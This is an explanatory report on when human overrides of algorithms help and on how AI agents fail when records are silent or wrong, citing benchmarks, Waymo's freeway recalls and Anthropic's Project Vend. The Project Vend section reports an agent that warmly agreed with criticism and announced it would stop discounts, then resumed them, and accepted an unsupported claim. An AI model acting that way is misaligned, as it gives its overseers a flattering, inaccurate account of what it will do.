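Staff caught many of the tool's scoring errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The tool also flagged the highest-risk reports, which staff could drop only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, compared with 57% of those that should not have been flagged. Outside this highest-risk group, they were much worse at noticing when a score was too high.

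Staff had listened to the call and could also open the county's database, which still held the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. Some corrections may therefore have come from what a caller said, and others from checking the records that the score was supposed to summarise. The study is good evidence that people with their own access to the facts can protect an organisation from a faulty tool, but weaker evidence that they know things the records do not contain. These staff had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and newcomers who have always had a score may be less able to work without one.

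An experiment with a language-model agent raises the same doubt more sharply. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 students play a computer game in which they ordered stock for a shop. In each period the player chose how many units to order, and some orders arrived late or never. The score, or normalised reward, was

reward = (p × units sold − h × units left over) ÷ (p × total demand)

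where p is the profit on each unit, h is the cost of keeping one unit for one period, and leftovers count again in every period they stay on the shelf. Losses count as zero. A score of 1 would mean selling to every customer and never having anything left over.

A conventional program recommended an order based on average past demand. The agent saw this recommendation, the product description and the date, and could change the recommendation. Each student was supposed to play three products, each under a different randomly assigned arrangement, but some students did not finish. The researchers also ran the program and the agent without people, running the agent 100 times per product.

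| Who made the orders | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.376 |
| Agent, using the program's advice | 0.482 |
| Student, using the program's advice | 0.466 |
| Student, using advice from both and the agent's reasons | 0.534 |
| Agent, with guidance from a student every four periods | 0.464 |

Students who had the final say beat the agent working alone by a margin far too large to be luck, while those who gave only occasional guidance did no better than the agent. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes the comparison more trustworthy.

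Baek and colleagues compared the spread of scores with and without the agent. They calculated that at least 30% to 60% of students, depending on the product, did better with the agent than either they or the agent would have done alone. The average therefore rose not only because weaker students copied the agent and stronger ones ignored it. However, the average gain measured this way was clear for only one of the three products.

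The students helped most where the agent had reasoned badly. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the program kept counting them as in transit. The agent did not always detect this, and students ordered more to make up for the missing stock. When the product was a blazer, they ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached. They also reacted faster to jumps in demand.

All of these clues were on the agent's screen too. The students had never worked in the shop, and the game had no locked gate or oxygen tanker for them to know about. In terms of the formal test, they added to this agent's reading of X without bringing in anything from outside X. A better model might make the same corrections itself, and the models in the study, such as Gemini 3 Flash, are already a generation old. The experiment can't show whether experienced stock clerks would add more than the students did or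 less. They might add more because they know which supplier's promises to discount. They might add less because they have habits to unlearn and a reputation to protect, while the students played voluntarily and no grade depended on it.

### When to trust an override

In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) concludes that an organisation should let a better-informed worker with slightly different goals decide if it would make the same choices as him once it knew what he knows. Without such a test, a firm that cannot tell good overrides from bad ones may be tempted to allow all of them or none.

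Suppose the hospital would turn a trailer away if the chance of it getting stuck were above 20%, while the porter, who has to face the stranded driver, would turn it away above 10%. If the porter knows whether the tanker is coming, the chance is either 60% or 5%. He and the hospital would agree in both cases, so the hospital should leave the decision to him. If he has only a hunch, which puts the chance at either 8% or 15%, the hospital would accept the trailer in both cases but he would refuse it at 15%, so the hospital does better to decide for itself. Xu also shows that always giving a person the final say can make some decisions worse than having no person involved.

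Deciding whose overrides to trust takes a lot of data. With about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but couldn't reliably identify which ones did. A porter might produce 20 useful pairs in a year. If he picked the failing booking in 14 of them, the same success rate as in the earlier example, he would be less than two standard deviations above chance. Seniority can't replace a track record, because the better judges had no more experience than the others.

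Sorting overrides by type of case gives larger samples, because the hospital can pool every porter's objections to long trailers at the rear dock. It also fits the evidence better. The hotline staff were good at spotting scores that were too low but poor at spotting most that were too high, and ambulance dispatchers knew more than the software about crews and roads but had no such advantage in judging illness by phone. The size of an override may also be a useful guide. Baek and colleagues cite an analysis by Fildes and others of forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where small manual adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and large ones to improve it.

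A stated reason is the most useful evidence, because someone can check it straight away. If a porter's reason is "The tanker is due at seven," one phone call can confirm or refute it, however few overrides the porter has made. Reasons also let the hospital group overrides in a way that the booking records do not. Some people, however, will give whatever reason sounds best. A worker with tacit knowledge may be unable to explain their reason, so an override without one is unproven but may still be right.

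When the hospital is unsure about an override, it can consider how much harm a mistake would do. Sending a short truck when a long one would have fitted wastes a little money, so the hospital can accept that change on a porter's word. It can also pick some of these uncertain overrides at random and let the agent's booking stand, to see what would have happened without the porter's change. It should limit this test to supplies such as paper towels, because a failed delivery of dialysis fluid could harm patients.

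## When the records are silent or wrong

A porter who objects to a booking can explain that the tanker is due at seven. The agent that made the 7.30 booking had no such warning, so its assumptions about the dock all came from records or its training. An agent in that position typically searches for whatever seems relevant, relies on the record that looks most official, fills the remaining gaps with what is normal elsewhere, and acts. Each step is sensible and usually works, which makes the failures hard to spot.

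### From a search to a booking

A search finds documents that resemble the request. To book a delivery, the hospital's agent looks for records about deliveries and the dock, and finds the calendar and the site plan. It may never open the gate log, because nothing in the task suggests that a list of vehicles entering the site matters.

An agent can find a genuine rule but miss another that overrides it. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, by Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues at the software company SAP (2026), gives an example from purchasing. A firm's written procedure lets staff accept price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, but its procurement policy requires compliance review for every discrepancy on medical equipment. If a preferred supplier charges €200 too much for an infusion pump, an agent that has found only the procedure will pay the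 invoice, and anyone who checks its reasoning will see that it followed a real rule.

When records disagree, the agent has to decide which to believe. A contract or a site plan is usually more reliable than a remark on the phone, because people take more care over it. But people draw up contracts and plans at the start and often settle later changes in a call or a message, so the newest facts may be in the least official records.

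The agent then fills the gaps with assumptions based on typical sites. For example, neither the plan nor the calendar shows whether a long trailer has room to turn at every hour of the day. At most docks a free slot means a usable dock, so unless the agent stops to ask, it assumes the same here. People also need such assumptions to plan deliveries, but the assumptions are most likely to fail where a local constraint makes a site different from most others.

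The finished plan may not show which parts came from records and which were assumed. A nuclear fusion scientist told Hou and colleagues that ChatGPT sounds just as confident when it is wrong. When he proposes a hypothesis himself, he wants to be able to say that it might not be entirely true.

Finally, the agent's action becomes another record. No tanker comes on most mornings, so after a few months an agent that checks the log for precedents will find dozens of long trailers that used the rear dock at 7.30 without trouble.

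### Why a wrong entry can be worse than a blank

The calendar showed the dock as free that Tuesday. This meant only that nobody had booked it, but the agent took it to mean that a trailer could use it. If the entry had been blank, the agent would have had a reason to look further. A zero in a database can be just as ambiguous. Someone may have checked and found nothing, or the software may have filled in a zero because nobody entered anything.

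Fixed lists of reasons cause similar trouble. Suppose a carrier makes its drivers choose a reason for each late delivery from "traffic", "breakdown", "paperwork", "goods refused" or "site not ready". None of these fits an oxygen hose across the turning space, so a driver stuck behind the cordon chooses "site not ready". An agent that analyses a year of these codes may conclude that the porters start work too late and recommend an earlier shift. If the drivers had left the reason blank, someone would have had to ring a driver and ask.

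A field that is nearly always right can still mislead, because people tend to ask about doubtful cases. Suppose 1,000 contracts all show a customer credit of zero, and the zero is correct for 960 of them. An agent that relies on the field would be right 96% of the time if staff asked about contracts at random. But staff have more reason to ask about the other 40, where a customer is expecting money. If they ask about all 40 and 60 of the rest, 40 of the agent's 100 answers will be wrong.

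### A company built to contain hidden facts

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a case much like this one. They work at Eon, which developed the benchmark. Their program generates a fictional financial-technology firm with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents. Agents can read this data but not change it, using simulated versions of business software that include Salesforce (customers and contracts), Zendesk (support tickets) and Gong (call transcripts). Because the program generates all the company's data, it can also compute the exact answer to each question.

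Some questions come with every rule the agent needs, either in the question itself or in a company document. One example is what percentage of customers in each size class have an urgent ticket still open. The agent has to match 250 customers with 3,000 tickets, but it doesn't have to work out which records to believe.

The researchers then added eight questions, each pointing to a record that gives the wrong answer. The right answer depends on a hidden fact, which no document states but other available records imply.

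One of these questions asks what service credit a customer called Dovewood Analytics is "actually owed" on its contract. A service credit is a discount for service that falls short of what the contract promised. To get the expected answer, an agent has to do the following:

1. Look up the contract in Salesforce. It runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024, and its service-credit field shows 0. An agent that stops here will answer that Dovewood gets nothing.
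2. Search the transcripts of Dovewood's 23 calls. At the end of one, on 22 August 2024, the salesperson offers a credit that she says is "not in the contract paperwork yet". Dovewood will get five percentage points for every calendar month of the contract in which it opened an urgent ticket, up to a limit of 15, starting from the first such month.
3. Check the tickets in Zendesk. Dovewood opened eleven, of which four were urgent. Those four date from December 2023 and from March, May and September 2024.
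4. Apply the salesperson's rule:

credit = min(5 × 4, 15) = 15%

5. Count the months from December 2023 to September 2024, which makes ten.

The agent has to give the percentage, the starting month and the number of months, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. None of the steps is difficult. The main obstacle is that the agent must doubt the zero enough to go through the calls.

A cautious finance clerk might dispute the benchmark's answer, which treats the salesperson's spoken offer as binding. Such an offer may not bind a firm until a manager approves it, and until then zero could be correct. In a real firm, experienced staff would also know whether the company honours such promises, something the contract does not show.

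### How the agents did

When they could run code, the four strongest of the six models correctly answered 22 to 25 of the 27 stated-rule questions. Code makes a large difference because a script can read thousands of records and return only the result. GPT-6 Astra answered 24 questions correctly with code and 8 without.

For the hidden-fact questions, Gruenbaum and colleagues ran six models in two agent programs, only one of which could run code. The resulting 12 agents tried every question three times, for 24 attempts each. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 without code, got 18 right. The same model with code got 15. GPT-6 Astra got 13 without code and 12 with it, and none of the other four models got more than 6 in either program.

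Claude Sonnet 5 matched Fable 5.1 on the stated-rule questions, scoring 25 out of 27, but scored only 6 out of 24 here. A hospital that chose an agent for its skill at calculating from records could therefore still know little about whether the agent would notice a wrong record.

The eight questions varied widely in difficulty:

| What the question asked | Where the evidence was | Correct attempts (of 36) |
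|---|---|---|
| Who has left a customer's company | Remark on a call | 21 |
| Why a customer dropped a planned purchase | Remark on a call | 13 |
| What sales a salesperson is now committed to | Method behind an old report | 12 |
| What service credit a customer should get | Remark on a call | 10 |
| Which planned feature a lost deal was waiting for | Remark on a call | 10 |
| Which of two recorded amounts the forecast uses | Label naming the main system | 7 |
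| Which renewal offer a customer signed | Dates on the offers and contract | 1 |
| Which engineer has the most open roadmap tasks | Date an old project stopped changing | 0 |

The question about the dropped purchase includes a misleading reason code. The salesperson chose "Timing revisit next year" from a fixed list, but on a recorded call, someone from the customer's side explained that the board had cancelled because of an outage.

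For the question about two amounts, a label on one record names the other system as the main one, and Fable 5.1 got it right in all six attempts. The last two questions have no such label. To find out which renewal offer the customer signed, an agent has to notice that only one offer's price was still valid on the signing date. For the roadmap question, it has to notice that one of two similar projects stopped changing some time ago. Together, the agents got these two questions right once in 72 attempts. (The paper's abstract gives 84 attempts, but 12 agents trying two questions three times each makes 72.)

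Guessing would have worked better on the renewal question. The customer had received three offers, so a random pick would be right about a third of the time. The four agents that used Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra got none right in 12 attempts, compared with about four expected by chance. The attempts are not fully independent, because repeated attempts by one agent may share the same mistake. Still, the result suggests that something, such as a misleading record, led the agents towards the wrong offer.

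Those four agents also made fewer tool calls on the two hardest questions than on any others, averaging between 7 and 17, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six. They never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents read the record named in the question, found a plausible value and stopped. The low counts fit this explanation, but the researchers did not save the wrong answers or the individual tool calls, so an agent might instead have read all three offers and misunderstood the dates.

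The study covers one generated company, and each agent made so few attempts that the 95% confidence interval for the best agent runs from 55% to 88%. Nobody has measured how well people would do with the same records, so some questions may be hard for everyone. The clues on calls are artificial, because the program adds each remark to the end of a conversation about something else. Eon also has an interest in the outcome, since a benchmark the best models had already solved would be of little use.

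The results make it seem less likely that an agent at the hospital would work out the oxygen rule from the gate log. The log contains the hardest kind of evidence, a pattern of dates and times with no remark or label pointing to it. An agent that had already found a free slot in the calendar would have little reason to look there.

### What scientists could not convey to an AI

Every hidden fact in the benchmark leaves a trace in the records, because otherwise no program could grade the answer. In interviews with Hou and colleagues, scientists described knowledge that leaves little or no trace. A student who tests robots at desert and volcano sites could not get useful help from ChatGPT with a mechanical fault because she could not describe how the robot was moving. A primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight but attributes this to intuition. The fusion laboratory's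 scientists must decide whether a measurement is good enough or needs repeating, and one said there isn't always a clear right answer.

Staff at a neuroengineering company considered automating the placement of fragile tissue samples under a microscope but decided to leave it to people. One of them described what happens when a pipette falls on the floor. The person has to put down whatever they are holding, replace the pipette and decide whether to change gloves, and no two interruptions are quite alike.

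Hou and colleagues group these cases as knowledge that AI cannot match, but some of it looks easier for AI to acquire than the rest. A video might have shown the robot's fault better than the student's words did. Software could learn to recognise the chimpanzees from enough labelled photographs, although the researcher considered existing tools far from adequate. Judging whether a measurement is acceptable looks harder to teach, because it depends on the laboratory's shared standards, which change over time.

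Working conditions also keep information out of the records. The fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks from its clean room. A neuroscientist keeps electronic devices out of his experiment room because their signals could interfere with his recordings. People in these rooms have to wait until they come out to record what they noticed, and the robotics student admitted that she later forgets parts of what she did. These laboratories may have the least detailed records of their most delicate work.

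### Closed lanes on the freeway

Sensors can supply some of what written records leave out, but a system that monitors the road continuously can still fail when road arrangements change temporarily. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, does not use a general-purpose AI agent to drive its cars, but the cars face a similar problem because they have to combine stored road information with what their sensors detect.

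Waymo described two sets of failures to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area. Waymo attributed the failures to its software not recognising the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

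The road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures, so a record of them must have existed. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures better and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that entered one. It also updated the software to recognise construction zones and slow down in them. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

These changes did not solve the problem. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes another incident that month, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then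 suspended its freeway service elsewhere.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy, and in the meantime was keeping all 4,488 of its cars off freeways.

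A second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. A hand signal leaves no record that a car can check once the officer is out of sight.

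Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 220 million miles (2026) found 82% fewer injury crashes.

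But these figures are of little use for judging how Waymo's cars handle closed freeway lanes, because Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and entering a closed lane does not count as a crash if nobody hits anything. Human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, and without comparable figures for them, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do it more often. The incidents do show that a system can be safer than people on average and still repeat one kind of mistake for months. The hospital's agent could likewise make better bookings than the porters on most days and still fail every time the tanker comes.

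### What better search would fix

Kirchdorfer and colleagues argue that large organisations already have most of the knowledge their agents need, but in a form that agents cannot use reliably. They propose breaking policies and procedures down into single rules and storing them in one place shared by all agents. Each entry would record when a rule applies, what it requires, why it exists and which document it came from. Staff would approve changes and settle conflicts. An agent handling the infusion pump invoice would then be more likely to receive the compliance rule along with the €250 limit. If the firm lowered that limit to €100, it would need to change only one entry.

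This would fix failures where somebody has already written the rule down. Hidden facts require more, because an agent has to compare records that nobody has connected. A firm can make that easier by marking old projects and offers as superseded, since Fable 5.1 never missed the label that named the main system. It could also tell the agent to look for a second source before relying on any field that decides the answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written list of the facts that employees learn in their first weeks, but they haven't yet measured how much this would help.

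Search cannot help with an arrangement that exists only at the site, such as a police blockade or an officer's hand signal. Waymo has failed both with arrangements like these and with planned closures, which it could look up the night before. Its cars have to recognise a blockade when they meet it, and recognising it does not help if the software then gives something else priority.

The tanker is also a mixed case. If the agent could have seen both the gate log and the low oxygen gauge reading on the Monday evening, it would have had reason to book a short truck as a precaution. But only the tanker driver's call confirmed that the tanker was coming the next morning, and nobody wrote the call down.

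## Noticing a gap, asking, and using the answer

The hospital's agent could still have found out about the tanker by ringing the porters' lodge. To avoid the problem that way, it would have had to suspect that the calendar and site plan left something out, work out that the porters would know, ask a question a porter could answer, and change the booking based on the answer. If it had failed at any of these steps, the long trailer would still have arrived at a blocked dock.

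### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up people's time, so an agent should not ask about everything. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance of a constraint the agent cannot see, L is the loss from breaking it, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a stuck trailer costs the hospital £600 more than a short truck would have, and a call to the lodge takes up £5 of people's time. An agent that puts p at 2% expects to lose £12 by staying silent, so it rings. An agent that puts p at 0.5% expects to lose £3, so it goes ahead and books. The two agree about the cost of the trailer and the call, and differ only in their guess about something neither has seen.

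*Value of Information* (2026) sets out a more general version. The agent works out how good its best decision would be after each possible answer, averages these values, and subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. If no question gives a positive result, it acts. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that information has no positive value unless it changes the agent's beliefs, its authority to act or the value of its options.

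The simple rule also leaves out the option of booking a short truck without asking. If that costs £40 more on mornings when a long trailer would have fitted, then at p = 2% the expected costs are £5 for asking, £12 for booking the long trailer without asking, and about £39 for the short truck. If nobody at the lodge answers, the agent should still book the long trailer, switching to the short truck only once p passes 6.25%, where 600p = 40(1 − p).

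The weak point is the estimate of p. A model trained on material from many sites can only estimate it from what usually happens. If one booking in 200 across all docks fails because a free slot is unusable, 0.5% is a good estimate, and an agent that never asks will do well on average. But if the tanker blocks one early slot in ten at this hospital, the expected loss there is £60 a booking, twelve times the cost of asking. Nothing in the calendar would lead the agent to raise its estimate. More training on other sites would make the 0.5% figure more precise, but no more accurate for this hospital. An operator can partly compensate by telling the agent to assume a higher p at a site where it has just started.

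### Why constant questions also fail

An agent could avoid estimating p by asking every time. But at forty bookings a day, asking would cost the hospital £200 daily, and the porters would soon start answering without checking.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured this trade-off with eight models on simulated customer-service and shopping tasks. The simulated customers revealed their preferences only when asked. The researchers gave each conversation an attention cost of

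Σ (1 + e + w)

summed over the agent's questions, where e runs from 0 to 1 with the effort of reading the question, and w from 0 to 1 with how avoidable it was. Another model scored both. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per conversation. Limiting them to between one and three questions cut the attention their questions required by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward for completing tasks. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any other model.

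A fixed limit on questions suits work in which most mistakes do about the same amount of harm. At the hospital, the agent might use its last question on paper towels and have none left for dialysis fluid. It would do better if it knew how valuable people's time was, and agents do respond to this information. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks when told that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer questions. When told that the user was an executive whose time was valuable, it reached 56%, but each question helped more.

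### Suspecting that something is missing

An agent has to think of a question before it can weigh up whether to ask it. The benchmark *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) gave 16 models 205 everyday requests on a simulated iPhone. Each request had an unstated requirement that the agent could discover by looking around the phone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of her earbuds. Connecting the earbuds is easy, but the phone's sound balance is set far to the right. To pass, the agent has to check the sound settings, centre the balance, send the full sound to both earbuds and make sure the podcast is still playing.

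The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which a model met only some requirements, and found that agents often acted on what they first saw without checking a calendar or a setting. The researchers deliberately made the benchmark hard, keeping only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models are also several generations old, though newer ones were not always better, since GPT-5 passed 44.9% and its successor GPT-5.1 only 20.5%. The agents could not ask the user anything, so the test measures whether they suspected a gap and searched for the answer, but not whether they would have asked.

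Other research suggests that a model can recognise a gap and still not ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When told to look for ambiguity, most models recognised it in well over half of the ambiguous questions. When told to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. A tidy calendar might similarly discourage an agent from ringing the lodge.

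These models are no newer than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and many called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was just a tendency to say yes. A wrong trivia answer does almost no harm, so by the rule above there was little reason to ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's entire task with "xxxx", and some models noted that the task was missing but took an action anyway.

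The newest models are much better at this, provided that something prompts them. In November, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations were in that name. They varied what the agent's search returned and counted how often it went ahead without asking:

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
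|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave no sign of a second reservation, the newest models went ahead almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better. If everything an agent can look up is the same in two situations, it is equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question. Any added caution would therefore apply to both situations, including the one where it isn't needed. The oxygen gauge doesn't have this problem, unlike the dock calendar, so giving the agent access to the gauge would help more than telling it to be careful.

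The hospital could also add a line to the calendar saying that it does not show oxygen deliveries. The newest models would probably respond to it. But in the experiment, they rarely went ahead after such a note, even when only one record existed, so the agent might call the lodge about every booking. A warning that appears only when the gauge is low would lead to fewer calls.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, an online shop in which two customers shared a name and postcode. The shop's search returned whichever customer came first in its files. When that was the wrong customer, two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. The researchers then changed the search to require a street address before returning any account. With this change, a group of earlier agents never changed the wrong account and completed as many tasks as when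 there was only one customer. The simulated customers always knew their address and gave it truthfully.

### Finding the right person and the right question

Many tests give the agent a single person who knows every missing fact, so it never has to work out whom to ask. At the hospital, the agent's obvious contact would be the purchasing manager who set it up, but she would look at the same calendar and confirm that the slot was free. The porters' lodge might not be on the agent's list of contacts.

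*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, January 2026) came closer to this situation with a benchmark called Trainee-Bench. An agent joins a simulated office as a trainee and receives two to six tasks, some with deadlines. It has to find out which files or colleagues have the information it needs. Gemini 3 Flash completed 35% of the tasks, the most of the seven models in the main comparison. GLM-5, which the researchers added later, completed 45%.

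They also compared exploring alone with receiving guidance. On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4o reached 24% of the checkpoints alone and 83% when people gave it increasingly explicit hints. Repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 4 percentage points. The hints were meant to make planning easier, so some of the gain came from advice about how to do the job rather than from facts the model lacked. The comparison shows how much hints helped GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but not whether it could have obtained them by asking, because people gave them without being asked.

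Newer models have trouble with that too. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) tested four of them on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. An operator knew facts that were missing from the agent's records, and the agent could ask about them before submitting a plan. In one task, the first of two vehicles had to be back at the depot by 10.00 that day, not by 11.40 as recorded. The second had to be back by 10.40. Only the first vehicle's deadline changes the best plan, although the two facts sound equally important.

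To measure how much a fact mattered, the researchers calculated

Δ = min over plans x of max(ℓ₀(x), ℓ₁(x))

where ℓ₀(x) is the loss from plan x if the fact is false, and ℓ₁(x) is the loss if it is true. This finds the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, as a short truck might be at the dock. If one plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero and there is no reason to ask.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Unworkable after up to two revisions |
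|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the researchers supplied every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of the models' plans were unworkable, so most failures came from missing information. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that did not. On most of the larger tasks, they were no more likely to learn the facts that mattered than the ones that did not. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions on each of these tasks and learned 37% of the facts that mattered.

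The test was harder than some real sites because the rules let operators answer only questions about a specific object, so the agent learned nothing by asking "Any other constraints?" A porter who heard that question would probably mention the tanker. The test was easier in other ways, because the operator always knew the answer and was always available. Even so, when 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan indicated that it was wrong without giving the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user did this only 7% of the time, so tests that rely on simulated users may overstate how much an agent will learn from a real person's objection.

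Agents also notice more gaps after they have begun the work. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written description. It solved 91% of these tasks with full information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing.

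Trinh and colleagues scored questioning as

2PR ÷ (P + R)

where P is the share of questions that were relevant and R is the share of gaps the agent asked about. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions, four of them relevant, scores only 14.5%. When they trained a smaller model to raise this score, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. Poor questioning therefore seems to be partly a result of what developers have rewarded.

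At the dock, the timing and wording of the question would both matter. If the agent asked on Friday whether the rear dock was free on Tuesday at 7.30, a porter could truthfully say yes. If it asked on Monday evening whether a 13.6-metre trailer would have room to turn, he would already have heard from the tanker driver. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, and notes that an agent can do other work while it waits for an answer. The hospital's agent could make provisional bookings during the week, then ask one question each evening about all the next day's long trailers.

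### Being told and carrying on

Sometimes an agent doesn't have to ask. For about a month in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system. Claudius's instructions said it could ask Andon Labs' staff questions for free, so c was close to zero.

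A customer told Claudius that it was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, but Claudius made no change. An employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

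In both cases, someone with local knowledge had told Claudius a clear, relevant fact. Claudius never changed its plan for the Coke, and it changed its approach to discounts only temporarily, which is partly a problem of memory. Anthropic suspected that training to be helpful had made Claudius too willing to grant requests. The same training may explain why it warmly agreed with a criticism and then gave the next customer a discount.

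Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and research prices in a web browser. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, and considered such compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared during this phase.

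A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and missed many of the same things.

This time, at least one warning worked. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. When a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, the chief executive agent cancelled the plan. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic had changed the model, tools and instructions, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. A legal ban is also easier to act on than the news about the Coke, because Claudius had to work out how to respond to that news.

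An agent can also be too quick to believe what people say. In the same phase, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job.

Zhao and colleagues found that whether agents check a claim may depend on what it is about. When users made false claims such as saying that an account they wanted to close had no projects attached, earlier agents went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when users made no such claim. The claim seemed to prompt them to check. But when users wrongly said that there was only one matching reservation, the agents went ahead in 78% of runs, up from 65%. These agents seemed to check claims about the record in front of them but accept claims about records they could not see. The agent should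 accept a porter's word that no tanker is coming more readily when the gauge is high than when it is low.

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In San Francisco, an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, manages a shop called Andon Market. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September 2026 that the shop was losing money but that its staff were satisfied.

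In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and had to be reminded of it first. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna had given repeated warnings, that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal, and that the case highlights agents' difficulty acting without a direct prompt. These are news reports about individual businesses, so they cannot show how often such lapses happen.

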